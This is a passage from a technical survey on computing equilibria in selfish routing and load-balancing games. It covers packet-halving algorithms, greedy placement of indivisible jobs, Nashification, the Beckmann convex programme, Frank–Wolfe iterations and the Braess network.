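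The left side increases with x_i, so bisection finds the total load. Each player's share is then (γ_k − ℓ_i(x_i))/ℓ_i'(x_i). The algorithm finds S by adding players in order of decreasing level until the next player's level is no higher than the server's latency. Summing a player's shares over all servers gives the traffic that corresponds to its level.

The algorithm must still find the levels at which these amounts match the players' actual traffic. Raising one player's level increases that player's traffic and never increases anyone else's, so a nested search is possible. The algorithm fixes a level for player 1, then calls itself on the remaining players to find levels that give them the right traffic. If player 1 then has too much traffic, its level was too high, and otherwise it was too low.

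With n servers, the search takes O(nK² (log(KΨ/ε))^K) steps, where Ψ bounds the latencies and their derivatives and ε is the tolerance for differences in marginal latency. The number of players, K, is in the exponent because each player adds another layer of bisection. At 30 halvings per layer, two players require 900 combinations of levels, five require about 24 million, and ten require about 590 trillion.

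The second algorithm is exponential in the number of servers instead. On parallel servers, a player with more traffic uses every server that a smaller player uses. Players who use the same set of servers are therefore next to each other when listed by size, and there are at most n such groups. The sum of the best-response conditions over a group depends only on the group's total load, so replacing its members with equal players of the same combined size leaves every server's total load unchanged. Equal players share a level, so the search needs only one layer of bisection per group.

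The groups are unknown in advance, so the algorithm tries every possible grouping. With 100 players and three servers, there are 5,151 groupings, each with at most 27,000 combinations of levels, so it checks at most about 139 million cases, compared with 30^100 for the first algorithm. Once the total loads are known, ℓ_i(x_i) and ℓ_i'(x_i) are constants, and finding each player's share is the affine problem from before. If the shares don't add up to the total loads, the grouping was wrong.

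Both algorithms assume that latencies and their derivatives stay bounded up to the total traffic Λ. Queues violate this assumption if any server's capacity is below Λ. However, some server must have at least an average amount of spare capacity, which limits every player's level and therefore the latency of every server in use. Replacing the latency function above that limit with a smooth convex function that stays finite removes the problem without changing the equilibrium.

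On general networks, where several equilibria may exist, Bhaskar and Lolakapuri prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium keeps every player's cost within a given limit. Their proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For each number, they build a copy of a small network game with three equilibria and multiply its costs by that number. Two players pass through all the copies. Switching between two of a copy's equilibria shifts cost from one of these players to the other, while the third equilibrium raises their combined cost. Both players can stay within the limit only if the numbers split evenly. On parallel servers, the question is no harder than finding the equilibrium, because there is only one.

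### Packet halving

Players may also experience different latencies at the same server, for instance because one dispatcher is closer to it than another. If these latencies are affine, *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games* (Harks and Timmermans, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any number of players and servers. The algorithm requires each player to route its traffic in packets of a common size p. A packet equilibrium is a routing in which no player can gain by moving packets, and because costs are convex, it is enough to check moves of a single packet. The algorithm starts with large packets and repeatedly halves them.

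1. Choose a packet size larger than any player's traffic. Nobody can send even one packet, so the empty routing is an equilibrium.
2. Halve the packet size. Some players may now gain from moves that were too coarse before. Let the player with the most to gain move one packet. This leaves one server a packet short and another with a packet too many, so the algorithm follows chains of further moves that fill the gap and pass on the surplus. Repeat until nobody gains.
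3. If a player still has at least one packet's worth of unassigned traffic, add a packet on the server where it costs that player least. Only players on that server may now want to leave. If one does, its packet goes to another server, where the same may happen, until the surplus settles.
4. Return to step 2 until the packets are small enough to reveal which servers each player uses in the equilibrium with divisible traffic.
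5. Solve the linear equations that make each player's marginal latency equal on those servers.

For example, suppose player A has 2 units of traffic and latencies 1 + x and 2 + x on two servers, and player B has 1 unit and latencies 1 + x and 1 + 2x. With packets of size 2, only A can send one, and it chooses server 1. With packets of size 1, A moves one of its two packets to server 2, and B sends its only packet to server 1. Nothing changes at size 1/2. At size 1/4, B moves one packet to server 2, leaving 3/4 on server 1 and 1/4 on server 2. Both players now use both servers, and solving the equations gives the exact equilibrium, in which A sends 10/9 to server 1 and 8/9 to server 2, and B sends 7/9 and 2/9.

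The method is fast because each equilibrium is close to the next. Harks and Timmermans prove that a packet equilibrium differs from the divisible one by less than np in the total load on any server and less than n²p in any player's load. The loads also stay within a similar distance of the previous equilibrium while the algorithm repairs the routing after a halving. The number of moves per round therefore depends on the numbers of players and servers, not the number of packets. In an earlier algorithm without halving, the number of steps grew with the cube of the number of packets.

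The same closeness makes the last step rigorous. If the inputs are fractions, the equilibrium loads are too, and one can compute a lower bound on the positive loads. Once n²p is at most half this bound, a player's load is zero in the true equilibrium exactly when its packet load is below n²p. The required packet size p is tiny, about 5 × 10^(−18) for three players, three servers and whole-number inputs up to 10, but about 60 halvings are enough to reach it.

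The 2018 version gives a running time of O((Kn)³ + K²n^14 log(D/p)), where D is the largest amount of traffic any player controls. A correction to the journal version followed in 2022. The bound is polynomial, but n^14 is already 100 trillion for ten servers, so the bound is a poor guide to the method's speed in practice. On general networks, the problem is PPAD-complete with player-specific affine latencies.

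### Limits on groups of servers

In November 2026, Harks extended exact polynomial-time computation to players with limits on how much they may send to each group of servers. A contract might allow a player to send at most 2 units to any one server in a data centre and at most 3 to the whole data centre. The limits must have diminishing returns: adding a server to a group raises the limit by no more than adding it to a smaller group within that group. The routings that satisfy these limits and assign all the player's traffic form the base of a polymatroid. Parallel servers without group limits are the simplest case.

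Group limits complicate packet halving in two ways. First, moving a packet from one server to another may break a limit, so several packets may have to move at once. To compare equilibria at different packet sizes, Harks uses a 2025 theorem by Oki and Schwarcz about such simultaneous exchanges. Second, the limits must be multiples of the packet size, and rounding them can destroy diminishing returns. Suppose there are four servers and each group's limit is the number of servers in it. With packets of size 2, rounding up gives a limit of 2 for one server, 2 for two servers and 4 for three, so the third server adds more to the limit than the second. Harks fixes this by adding a correction that depends on the number of servers in the group, and capping the result at the player's total traffic, rounded down to whole packets. The correction shrinks as the packets do, and at packet size 1 the original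 limits apply again.

The proven bound grows with K^6 n^23 for each halving, and each step it counts is a substantial optimisation problem. Harks notes that sharper bounds remain to be found.

### What remains open for convex latencies

Harks also proves that the equilibrium is unique for all continuously differentiable, strictly increasing and convex latencies, even if the latencies differ between players and the players face group limits. This answers a question that Harks and Timmermans had left open. But the algorithm covers only affine latencies.

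The proofs for packet halving rely on latencies being affine. Player k's marginal latency on server i is then a constant plus b_i(x_i + x_{k,i}), so it is higher in whichever of two routings has the larger x_i + x_{k,i}. With curved latencies the slope changes with the load, and this comparison no longer works. The equilibrium loads may also be irrational, as they usually are for queues, so solving linear equations cannot recover them, although a close approximation would be enough.

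For general convex latencies and unequal players, Bhaskar and Lolakapuri compute equilibria in polynomial time only if the number of servers is fixed or the number of players is very small. Harks and Timmermans also use packets to approximate equilibria for convex latencies of bounded steepness, but the running time grows with the magnitude of the input numbers rather than their number of digits. None of these papers gives a polynomial-time algorithm for many unequal dispatchers and many queues or proves that the problem is hard.

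## Jobs that cannot be split

A large file transfer or computation often has to go to one server whole. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the standard model for this in 1999, in the paper that proposed the price of anarchy. It has m servers and n users (n previously counted servers), and user i has one job of size w_i. Server j has speed c_j, and its latency L_j is the total size of its jobs divided by c_j. Servers have no capacity limit. *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* (2025) notes that this is equivalent to scheduling jobs on machines, with a server's latency being the time its machine needs to finish all its jobs.

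If each user picks one server, the assignment is a pure equilibrium when no user can gain by moving. For a user i on server j, this means

L_j ≤ L_k + w_i/c_k for every other server k.

Wardrop's condition omits the last term because a tiny user's own job adds nothing to latency. A job that cannot be split raises the latency of the server it joins, so servers in use may have different latencies at equilibrium.

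Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou measure the social cost of an assignment by the highest latency on any server, and others use the sum of the users' latencies. The two measures can rank equilibria differently.

### Randomising is not splitting

A user may also choose a server at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If user k picks server j with probability p_{k,j}, then user i expects a latency on server j of

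(w_i + Σ_{k≠i} p_{k,j} w_k)/c_j.

The user's own job counts in full toward the load the user faces on a server, however small the probability of picking that server, because the whole job goes there whenever the user picks it. A splittable player who sends a tenth of its traffic to a server adds only that tenth to the load.

Suppose two users each have a job of size 1, and there are two servers of speed 1. If both users could split their jobs evenly, each server would have a load of 1 and a latency of 1. If each user instead picks a server by tossing a coin, the expected load on each server is still 1, but half the time both jobs land on the same server and have a latency of 2, so the expected latency is 1.5. This is an equilibrium, since neither user can do better while the other tosses a coin. In the earlier model, the routing probabilities divided a stream of many small jobs, so each server's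 long-run load was the same as if the stream had been split exactly.

### Placing the largest jobs first

Fotakis, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2009), in *The structure and complexity of Nash equilibria for a selfish routing game*, credit Kurt Mehlhorn with a short proof that a pure equilibrium always exists. For each assignment, list the server latencies from highest to lowest, and order the lists as in a dictionary, by the first entry where they differ. When a user gains by moving from server j to server k, both servers end up with a lower latency than j had before, so the new list comes earlier in the order. There are finitely many assignments, so one of them has the earliest list, and no user can gain by leaving it. (For jobs of equal size, Rosenthal's potential function gives another proof, which also works on networks.)

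There are m^n assignments, too many to search. Fotakis and colleagues find an equilibrium with a greedy algorithm:

1. Sort the jobs from largest to smallest.
2. Place each job in turn on the server where its latency, including its own size, would be lowest.

After every placement, the jobs placed so far are in equilibrium. Suppose this holds before a job of size w goes to server s. Users on other servers still can't gain by moving, because their latency is unchanged and no server has become faster. The new job went to s because its latency there, L_s, is at most L_k + w/c_k for every other server k. All the other jobs on s are at least as large as w, so their users wouldn't gain by moving to k either. Sorting takes O(n log n) steps and each placement compares m servers, so the total is O(n(m + log n)).

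The jobs must be placed from largest to smallest. With jobs of sizes 1, 1 and 2 and two equal servers, placing the smallest first gives loads of 3 and 1, and the user with the small job on the busier server would switch to the other. The paper's introduction mistakenly describes the sort as non-decreasing, but the pseudocode has the right order.

Suppose there is a fast server of speed 2, a slow one of speed 1, and jobs of sizes 6, 4, 3 and 2.

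| Job | Latency on the fast server | Latency on the slow server | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6 | fast |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | slow |
| 3 | 4.5 | 7 | fast |
| 2 | 5.5 | 6 | fast |

The algorithm ends with latencies of 5.5 and 4. This is one of three pure equilibria:

| Jobs on the slow server | Latency, fast server | Latency, slow server | Highest latency | Sum of users' latencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
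| 3 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 20.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |

The equilibrium with the worst highest latency has the lowest sum, because only one user suffers that latency.

### Many jobs of the same size

If all jobs are equal, the input gives only their number n, which takes about log n bits, so an algorithm that places jobs one at a time takes time exponential in the input length. Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria in Discrete Routing Games with Convex Latency Functions*, avoid this by moving jobs in chunks, much as packet halving does for splittable players. Their algorithm works for any latency functions that never fall as load grows.

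The algorithm starts from any assignment of n jobs to m servers, with a chunk size of n. It finds the server whose latency would be lowest after receiving a chunk. If any server holding at least one chunk has a higher latency than that, the algorithm moves a chunk from the slowest such server to the one it found. It repeats this until no such server remains, then halves the chunk size and continues. When a chunk is a single job, the algorithm stops once no job can lower its latency by moving, which is the definition of equilibrium. The algorithm takes O(m log m log n) steps. For a billion jobs on 100 servers, that is about 20,000 steps, compared with several billion for the greedy algorithm.

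The same method finds the assignment with the lowest sum of latencies. The discrete version of marginal latency is

h_j(x) = x ℓ_j(x) − (x − 1) ℓ_j(x − 1),

the increase in total delay when server j receives its x-th job. Gairing and colleagues prove that an assignment is optimal exactly when it is an equilibrium for h_j in place of ℓ_j, provided that x ℓ_j(x) is convex.

With equal jobs, pure equilibria can differ only through ties in latency. Suppose server j has more jobs in equilibrium A than in B, and server k has fewer. In A, a user on j would not gain by moving to k, so j's latency is at most k's latency with one more job, which is at most k's latency in B. By the same reasoning, k's latency in B is at most j's latency in A, so all these latencies are equal. According to *Nash equilibria with extreme total latency*, a greedy algorithm with a suitable tie-breaking rule finds both the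 best and the worst equilibrium by total latency. The difficulty of finding these equilibria on parallel servers therefore comes from unequal job sizes.

### When every user might pick every server

In a fully mixed equilibrium, every user picks every server with positive probability. If all jobs have size 1, all users must use the same probabilities p_j. Each server must offer the same expected latency λ, so

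1 + (n − 1)p_j = λc_j.

Adding this up over the servers gives λ = (n + m − 1)/C, where C is the total speed. If the formula gives the slowest server a zero or negative probability, no fully mixed equilibrium exists. Fotakis and colleagues then remove the slowest server and recompute the probabilities, repeating until every remaining probability is positive. This takes O(m log m) steps, and the result is still an equilibrium when the removed servers are available again.

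Divisible traffic of the same total size would have a latency of n/C, so randomising adds (m − 1)/C. With four unit jobs on servers of speeds 2 and 1, each user picks the fast server with probability 7/9 and expects a latency of 1.67. In the pure equilibrium, three jobs are on the fast server and one is on the slow one, and the average latency is 1.375, compared with 1.33 for divisible traffic. With 1,000 unit jobs on these two servers, randomising adds 0.1 percent to the latency of divisible traffic.

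Gairing and colleagues prove that for equal jobs and convex latencies, no equilibrium has a higher sum of expected latencies than the fully mixed one, if it exists. Suppose some user had a higher expected latency in another equilibrium. Since users pick only servers with the lowest expected latency, this user's expected latency would then be higher on every server than in the fully mixed equilibrium. For a given expected number of other users on a server, expected latency is highest when they all pick it with the same probability, because their number then varies most and latency is convex. The other users' average probability of picking each server would therefore be higher than in the fully mixed equilibrium. This is impossible for every server at once, because each user's probabilities add up to one.

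The proof fails without convexity. In a counterexample by Gairing and colleagues, four users share two identical servers whose latency is 1 with one job, 2 with two, and just above 2 with three or four. In a pure equilibrium, each server has two jobs and every user's latency is 2. If each user instead chooses a server by tossing a coin, the expected latency is about 15/8, because a third or fourth job barely increases latency and a user who is alone on a server has a latency of 1.

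For equal jobs on identical servers, all pure equilibria are optimal, so only equilibria in which jobs choose servers at random can be worse than the optimum. Gairing and colleagues show that if latency is x^d, the sum of expected latencies at equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to a fixed multiple of the optimum but never reaches it. The multiple is 2 for d = 1, 5 for d = 2 and 15 for d = 3. These are Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups.

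Researchers also conjectured that the fully mixed equilibrium is the worst when social cost is the expected highest latency. A counterexample from 2005 refuted this for jobs of different sizes. Fotakis and colleagues prove that computing this cost exactly for a given mixed equilibrium is #P-complete even with only three identical servers, which means that it is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem. However, it is easy to estimate the cost by drawing the users' choices at random many times and averaging the highest latencies.

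### The best and worst pure equilibria

The greedy algorithm may return any equilibrium. An operator might want the best one, to recommend it to users, or the worst one, to know how bad the outcome could be without guidance. With tiny users or splittable players on parallel servers, the equilibrium is unique under the usual assumptions, so finding any equilibrium also finds the best and the worst. Indivisible jobs may have many equilibria, so finding the best or worst requires ruling out all the others.

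Fotakis and colleagues prove that both searches are NP-hard for the highest latency, even when all servers have speed 1, so that latency equals load. Deciding whether some equilibrium has a highest latency of at most a given amount is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether one has a highest latency of at least a given amount. The proofs use 3-PARTITION, the known NP-complete problem of deciding whether 3m numbers, each between B/4 and B/2 and with a total of mB, can form m groups that each add up to B.

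The reduction for the best equilibrium turns each number into a job and uses m servers. If the groups exist, giving each group its own server makes every latency B, and no job can lower its latency by moving. Conversely, if the highest latency in some equilibrium is at most B, every server must carry exactly B, because the total load is mB. The jobs on each server then form one of the required groups.

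For the worst equilibrium, the construction adds another server and two large jobs of size B. The question is whether some equilibrium has a latency of at least 2B. If the groups exist, placing both large jobs on one server and one group on each of the others gives such an equilibrium. A user with a large job would still face a latency of B + B elsewhere, so nobody moves. Conversely, suppose an equilibrium has a server with latency at least 2B. Each of the other m servers must carry at least B, since otherwise any user on the slow server would gain by moving. The total load is (m + 2)B, so each of the others carries exactly B. A small job on the slow server would then gain by moving, so that server holds only the two large jobs, and the small jobs form the groups on the other servers.

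A simpler example of the same effect has two servers of speed 1 and jobs of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1. The best equilibrium puts a 2 and a 1 on each server, so the highest latency is 3. Putting both 2s on one server raises its latency to 4, but neither of their users gains by moving.

Gairing, Lücking and colleagues (2008) state that both problems are also NP-complete when social cost is the sum of the users' latencies, again with equal servers whose latency equals their load.

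### Nashification

The best equilibrium is hard to find exactly, but one can approximate it by finding a good assignment, stable or not, and then turning it into an equilibrium. Gairing, Lücking and colleagues call this conversion Nashification in *The Structure and Complexity of Extreme Nash Equilibria*, and require that it not raise the highest latency.

On identical servers, Nashification takes one pass through the jobs from largest to smallest. The algorithm removes each job and puts it on the server with the lowest latency, which may be the one it came from. The highest latency never rises, because the job's new latency is at most its old one. Moving a job to its best server also never gives the user of an equally large or larger job a reason to move, so the algorithm never has to revisit a job. The pass takes O(n log n) steps, including the sort.

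Applying Nashification to an assignment that minimizes the maximum latency gives an equilibrium that is just as good, so the best equilibrium matches the optimum. For any fixed ε > 0, Hochbaum and Shmoys's scheduling method finds an assignment within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum in polynomial time, and Nashification turns it into an equilibrium at least as good.

When speeds differ, moving a small job from a fast server to a slow one may free enough room on the fast server to attract a larger job. The algorithm in *Nashification and the Coordination Ratio for a Selfish Routing Game* (Feldmann, Gairing and colleagues) therefore has two phases. The first moves small jobs to the slowest servers that can take them without raising the highest latency, even if this leaves those users worse off. Users with small jobs can then gain only by moving to faster servers, and such moves never give satisfied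 users with larger jobs a reason to move. The second phase makes these moves, largest job first. The algorithm needs at most (m + 1)n moves and O(m²n) time.

If users switch to better servers in an arbitrary order, they also reach an equilibrium without raising the highest latency, but this may take far longer. Feldmann and colleagues construct cases on identical servers where users make on the order of 2^√n moves, even though each user always moves to their best server. Gairing and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether equilibrium can be reached in k selfish moves, even with two servers.

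No procedure can turn every assignment into a pure equilibrium without increasing the sum of latencies, as Nashification does for the maximum latency. For example, with two unit jobs and servers of speeds 1 and 0.4, placing one job on each server gives latencies of 1 and 2.5, and their sum of 3.5 is the lowest possible. But the user on the slow server can reduce their latency to 2 by moving to the fast one. In the only pure equilibrium, both jobs are on the fast server and the sum is 4.

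The worst equilibrium is hard even to approximate. On m identical servers, the highest latency in any pure equilibrium is at most 2 − 2/(m + 1) times the optimum, so every pure equilibrium, including the one the greedy algorithm finds, is within this factor of the worst. Gairing and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium that is guaranteed to be closer.

For two servers this factor is 4/3, which the example with jobs 2, 2, 1 and 1 reaches. *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* lists 3/2 for pure equilibria on two identical servers, but the ratio can be that high only when users choose at random, as the two coin-tossing users do. Czumaj and Vöcking (2002) proved in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria* that when speeds may differ and users may randomise, the worst ratio grows in proportion to log m / log log log m.

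### A fixed number of servers

With only a few servers, one can find the best and worst equilibria exactly if the job sizes are moderate whole numbers. Gairing and colleagues place the jobs one at a time and record every reachable combination of server loads, together with the smallest job on each server. This identifies the equilibria, because if the user with the smallest job on a server cannot gain by leaving, no other user there can. If W is the total size of the jobs and w the largest size, the search takes O(nmW^m w^m) steps, which is polynomial in the sizes but not in their number of digits. Recording the number of jobs on each server as well would extend the method to the sum of latencies.

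*The Fixed-Server Locality Gap of Count–Load Assignment Games* (Li and Ma, 2026) removes the dependence on job sizes for a related game. The social cost for a server is its number of jobs times their total size times a server-specific constant. If the constant is 1/c_j, this is the sum of its users' latencies. Users may also have fixed costs for reaching each server, a limited choice of servers, and the option of running the job on their own device.

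The amount a job adds to the sum depends on how many jobs share its server, so the algorithm tries every possible set of counts. If server j is to receive k_j jobs, a job of size w placed there adds k_j w/c_j to the sum, whichever other jobs are placed there. Finding the assignment with the smallest sum for these counts is a minimum-cost flow problem, which a standard algorithm solves in polynomial time. For n jobs and m servers, there are at most C(n + m, m) sets of counts, the number of ways to choose m items from n + m. For 100 jobs this is 176,851 with three servers and about 47 trillion with ten. The method runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of servers, but the exponent grows with that number. Li and Ma credit the idea of fixing the counts to earlier work by Drwal.

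This finds the best equilibrium only because each user's cost in this game is the entire increase in social cost that the user causes, including the delay to others. Social cost is then a potential function, so the assignment that minimizes it is an equilibrium. If users care only about their own latency, that assignment may be unstable, as with the two unit jobs above, and its social cost is only a lower bound on that of the best equilibrium.

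Even with these payments, users who improve one at a time can get stuck at a bad equilibrium. Li and Ma prove that with at most M servers, the worst ratio to the optimum grows as κ^(1 − 2^(−M)), where κ is the largest job size divided by the smallest. In their test of 2,800 randomly generated games with four users and up to four servers, only 295 had an equilibrium that was not optimal, and the worst of these was 76 percent above the optimum.

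## Many small users on a general network

On a road or data network, a user picks a path made up of several links, and paths may share links. Moving traffic between two paths can then change the latency of a third, so the paths no longer have the fixed ranking that the threshold algorithm relies on. We still assume tiny users of one kind, who all travel from an origin s to a destination t.

The network has n nodes and m links. Each link e has a latency function ℓ_e that is continuous and nondecreasing in the link's load. The load x_e on link e is the sum of the traffic f_P over all paths P that contain e. The latency of a path is the sum of the latencies of its links. At a Wardrop equilibrium, every path in use has the same latency τ and no other path is faster.

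The example here is a small network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. One route goes from s to t through node v, and another through w. The links s→v and w→t have latency x at load x, and the links v→t and s→w always have latency 1. A fifth link, v→w, has latency 0 and creates a third route, the shortcut s→v→w→t.

### The Beckmann programme

In their 1956 book *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed that the potential function for parallel servers works on any network. Their convex programme is to minimise

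Φ(x) = Σ_e ∫_0^{x_e} ℓ_e(s) ds

over all routings with f_P ≥ 0 and Σ_P f_P = Λ. The routings that minimise Φ are exactly the Wardrop equilibria.

Suppose first that a routing minimises Φ, and that a small amount δ of traffic moves from a path P in use to another path Q. Loads on links shared by both paths stay the same. Φ rises by about δ times the latency of each link only on Q and falls by about δ times the latency of each link only on P, so the net change is about δ times the latency of Q minus that of P. This change cannot be negative at a minimum, so no path is faster than P, which is Wardrop's condition.

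Conversely, let x be the loads at an equilibrium and y the loads in any other routing of the same traffic. Φ is convex because latencies never fall with load, so it lies above its tangents:

Φ(y) − Φ(x) ≥ Σ_e ℓ_e(x_e) y_e − Σ_e ℓ_e(x_e) x_e.

Both sums on the right use the equilibrium latencies. The first is at least Λτ, because no path takes less than τ, and the second equals Λτ, because every path in use takes exactly τ. Hence Φ(y) ≥ Φ(x), so the equilibrium x minimizes Φ.

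In the example, let a be the load on s→v and b the load on w→t, and let Λ = 1.5. Then v→t carries 1.5 − b and s→w carries 1.5 − a, so

Φ = a²/2 + b²/2 + (1.5 − a) + (1.5 − b) = (a − 1)²/2 + (b − 1)²/2 + 2.

The minimum is at a = b = 1. Each of the three paths then carries 0.5 and has latency 2.

Each link has the same latency in every equilibrium. Wang and colleagues explain that if two routings minimise Φ, so does any mixture of them, which is possible only if each link's latency is constant between its two loads. The path flows may differ between equilibria, though. For example, if one pair of parallel links follows another and each link carries half the traffic, users on the upper link of the first pair may all take the upper link of the second, or all take the lower one.

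### The social optimum and tolls

As on parallel servers, if xℓ_e(x) is convex on every link, the social optimum is the equilibrium when each latency ℓ_e is replaced by the marginal latency h_e. This replacement turns Φ into the total delay, because the integral of h_e from zero to x_e is x_e ℓ_e(x_e). Any algorithm for one routing can therefore compute the other if the latency functions are changed accordingly.

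An operator can create these conditions with tolls. If users value time equally and each pays x_e ℓ_e'(x_e) on link e, in units of time, their cost on that link is h_e(x_e) and their selfish choices lead to the optimum. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling Selfish Routing with Social Good*, credit this idea to Beckmann and colleagues too. The operator can instead charge a fixed toll, equal to x_e ℓ_e'(x_e) at the optimal load, but must then compute the optimum beforehand.

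With Λ = 1.5 in the example, the optimum sends 0.75 through v, 0.75 through w and nothing along the shortcut. The average latency is 1.75, compared with 2 at the equilibrium without tolls. Without tolls, users would switch from this routing to the shortcut, where the latency would be only 1.5. The tolls are 0.75 on each of the two links with variable latency. The shortcut uses both links, so its latency plus tolls is 3, compared with 2.5 on the other paths. Since 2.5 is more than the equilibrium latency of 2 without tolls, users gain only if the operator returns the money in some form.

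Choosing the best tolls is harder if the operator can't charge the full amount on every link. As a toll changes, paths come into or go out of use, and total delay has a kink at each such point. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Masiha, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for adjusting tolls or capacities here, and proves that it converges to a point where, roughly speaking, small adjustments no longer help. That point may not be the best choice overall.

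### Too many paths to list

A chain of 40 pairs of parallel links has 80 links but 2^40 paths, more than a trillion. The programme as stated has a variable for every path, so even writing it down could take exponential time.

But Φ depends only on the link loads. The programme can therefore use m loads as its variables, with one condition per node: inflow equals outflow, except that Λ leaves s and arrives at t. To turn the resulting loads into paths, follow loaded links from s to t, assign to that path the smallest load on it, subtract this amount from each of its links, and repeat. Every round empties at least one link, so m paths are enough. (If the loads contain a cycle, one can remove it first without raising Φ.)

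We can also check for equilibrium without listing paths. *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand* (Klimm and Warode, 2018) uses a condition on individual links. Let π_v be the shortest travel time from s to node v at the current latencies. The routing is an equilibrium exactly when every loaded link from v to w has latency π_w − π_v. A single shortest-path computation finds every π_v.

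The problem is now to minimise a convex function of m variables under linear constraints. Under mild conditions on the latencies, general methods such as the ellipsoid method do this in a number of steps polynomial in m and the number of digits required. Végh (2011), in *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for a Class of Minimum-Cost Flow Problems*, traces methods designed specifically for networks to Minoux, whose 1986 polynomial-time algorithm sends packets along the paths that currently increase the objective least and repeatedly halves the packet size. Harks and Timmermans later used packet halving for dispatchers on parallel servers.

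### The Frank–Wolfe method

A standard practical method, which Frank and Wolfe published in 1956, needs little more than a route planner. Starting from any routing, it repeats four steps:

1. Compute the latency of every link at its current load.
2. Find the fastest path at these latencies. The target is the routing that sends all traffic along this path.
3. Among all mixtures of the current routing and the target, find the one with the lowest Φ.
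4. Adopt this mixture as the current routing.

The latencies are the derivatives of Φ, so the target is the routing that would minimise Φ if latencies stayed fixed. But the target path slows down as traffic moves to it, so step 3 usually moves only part of the traffic. If links are queues, the target may exceed some link's capacity, but Φ grows without bound as a link nears capacity, so step 3 stops before any link reaches it.

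Suppose all 1.5 units in the example start on the shortcut, the fastest path when the network is empty. The table lists traffic and latencies for the path through v, the path through w and the shortcut, in that order.

| Steps taken | Traffic | Latencies | Next target | Share moved | Φ above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 3 | through v | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 2.5, 2, 2.5 | through w | 0.3 | 0.125 |
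| 2 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.7 | 2.05, 2.15, 2.2 | through v | 0.098 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.463, 0.406, 0.631 | 2.094, 2.037, 2.131 | through w | 0.061 | 0.0051 |

Paths tie for the first target, and the table uses the one through v. The first step moves a fraction g of the traffic to that path, which leaves a = 1.5 and makes b = 1.5(1 − g). With a = 1.5, Φ is lowest at b = 1, so g = 1/3.

The minimum of Φ is unknown during the computation, but by the tangent inequality above, Φ exceeds it by at most the current total delay minus Λ times the latency of the fastest path. After two steps, this bound is 3.225 − 3.075 = 0.15, and the true excess is 0.0125. The computation can stop when the bound is small enough.

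In this example, each later step removes roughly a third to a half of the remaining excess. This is unusually fast, because the equilibrium uses all three paths. In larger networks the equilibrium leaves most paths idle, so successive targets tend to pull the routing back and forth, and progress slows. In general, the excess after T steps is guaranteed to be at most a constant divided by T, so this isn't a polynomial-time method for high precision, although it is often good enough for traffic forecasts.

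Each step takes little computation because a fastest path is easy to find. Masiha and colleagues also consider users who choose tours through every node, where finding the best tour is NP-hard. Their version samples some of the tours and uses the best one sampled as the target. If the sample contains the optimal tour with probability κ, the guarantee becomes a constant divided by κT. A convex potential therefore does not ensure fast computation when even one user's best choice is hard to find.

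### The best theoretical bounds

*Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gives the fastest known algorithm for large networks. The algorithm runs in m^(1+o(1)) time, where the exponent approaches 1 as the network grows. It repeatedly sends flow around a cycle, which moves traffic from one stretch of path to another. It chooses a cycle with a nearly optimal ratio of improvement to a measure of length. Finding each cycle from scratch would take too long, so a data structure keeps track of good cycles as the flow changes.

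The paper's main theorem gives exact solutions, but only if each link's cost is proportional to its load, up to a fixed capacity. In the Beckmann programme, this means latencies that do not rise with load. A second theorem covers congestion by allowing any convex link cost that satisfies a technical condition, including powers of the load, which correspond to polynomial latencies. Its randomised algorithm finds a routing whose Φ is within exp(−(log m)^C) of the minimum, for any constant C. With 1,000 links and C = 2, this error is about 2 × 10^(−21).

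That bound is on Φ, not the loads. If every latency rises at a rate of at least b, a routing whose Φ is within ε of the minimum has loads within √(2ε/b) of the equilibrium loads, so 20 correct digits in Φ guarantee only about 10 in the loads. The theorem also assumes a single set of demands at the nodes, so it covers one origin and one destination but not several groups of users with different origin-destination pairs.

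Végh's algorithm finds exact solutions for quadratic link costs. The integral of an affine latency a_e + b_e x is a_e x + b_e x²/2, which is quadratic, so the algorithm can compute the equilibrium, as well as the optimum, for affine latencies. It is strongly polynomial and takes O(m⁴ log m) steps.

The algorithm starts by halving the packet size, as Minoux's does. Once a link carries more than 2n + m + 1 packets at the end of a round, later rounds cannot empty it, so it must be in use in the exact solution. From time to time, the algorithm assumes that it has identified all the links in use and solves the linear equations that would then hold. If the assumption is right, the result is the exact solution. If not, the algorithm either continues from the attempted solution with a smaller packet size or halves the packet size again. Végh proves that the algorithm identifies at least one more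 link every O(log n) rounds.

This kind of algorithm cannot extend beyond affine latencies. According to Végh, Hochbaum's lower bound already applies to parallel links whose cost functions are cubic polynomials, which correspond to quadratic latencies.

For 1,000 links, m⁴ is a trillion, compared with 1,000 for a linear bound. But neither bound determines which method is fastest on a real road network, because m^(o(1)) can include large factors and worst cases may be rare.

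### Every traffic level at once

An operator may want to know the equilibrium at every level of traffic. On n parallel servers this is easy to describe, because there are at most n activation thresholds and no load falls as traffic grows. *Series-parallel* networks, built from single links by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, behave similarly. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* proves that on these networks link loads need not fall as traffic grows, and that the set of fastest paths changes at most as many times as there are paths or links, whichever number is smaller.

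The Braess network is not series-parallel, and its shortcut loses traffic as the total grows:

| Offered traffic Λ | Traffic through v and through w (each) | Traffic on the shortcut | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | Λ | 2Λ |
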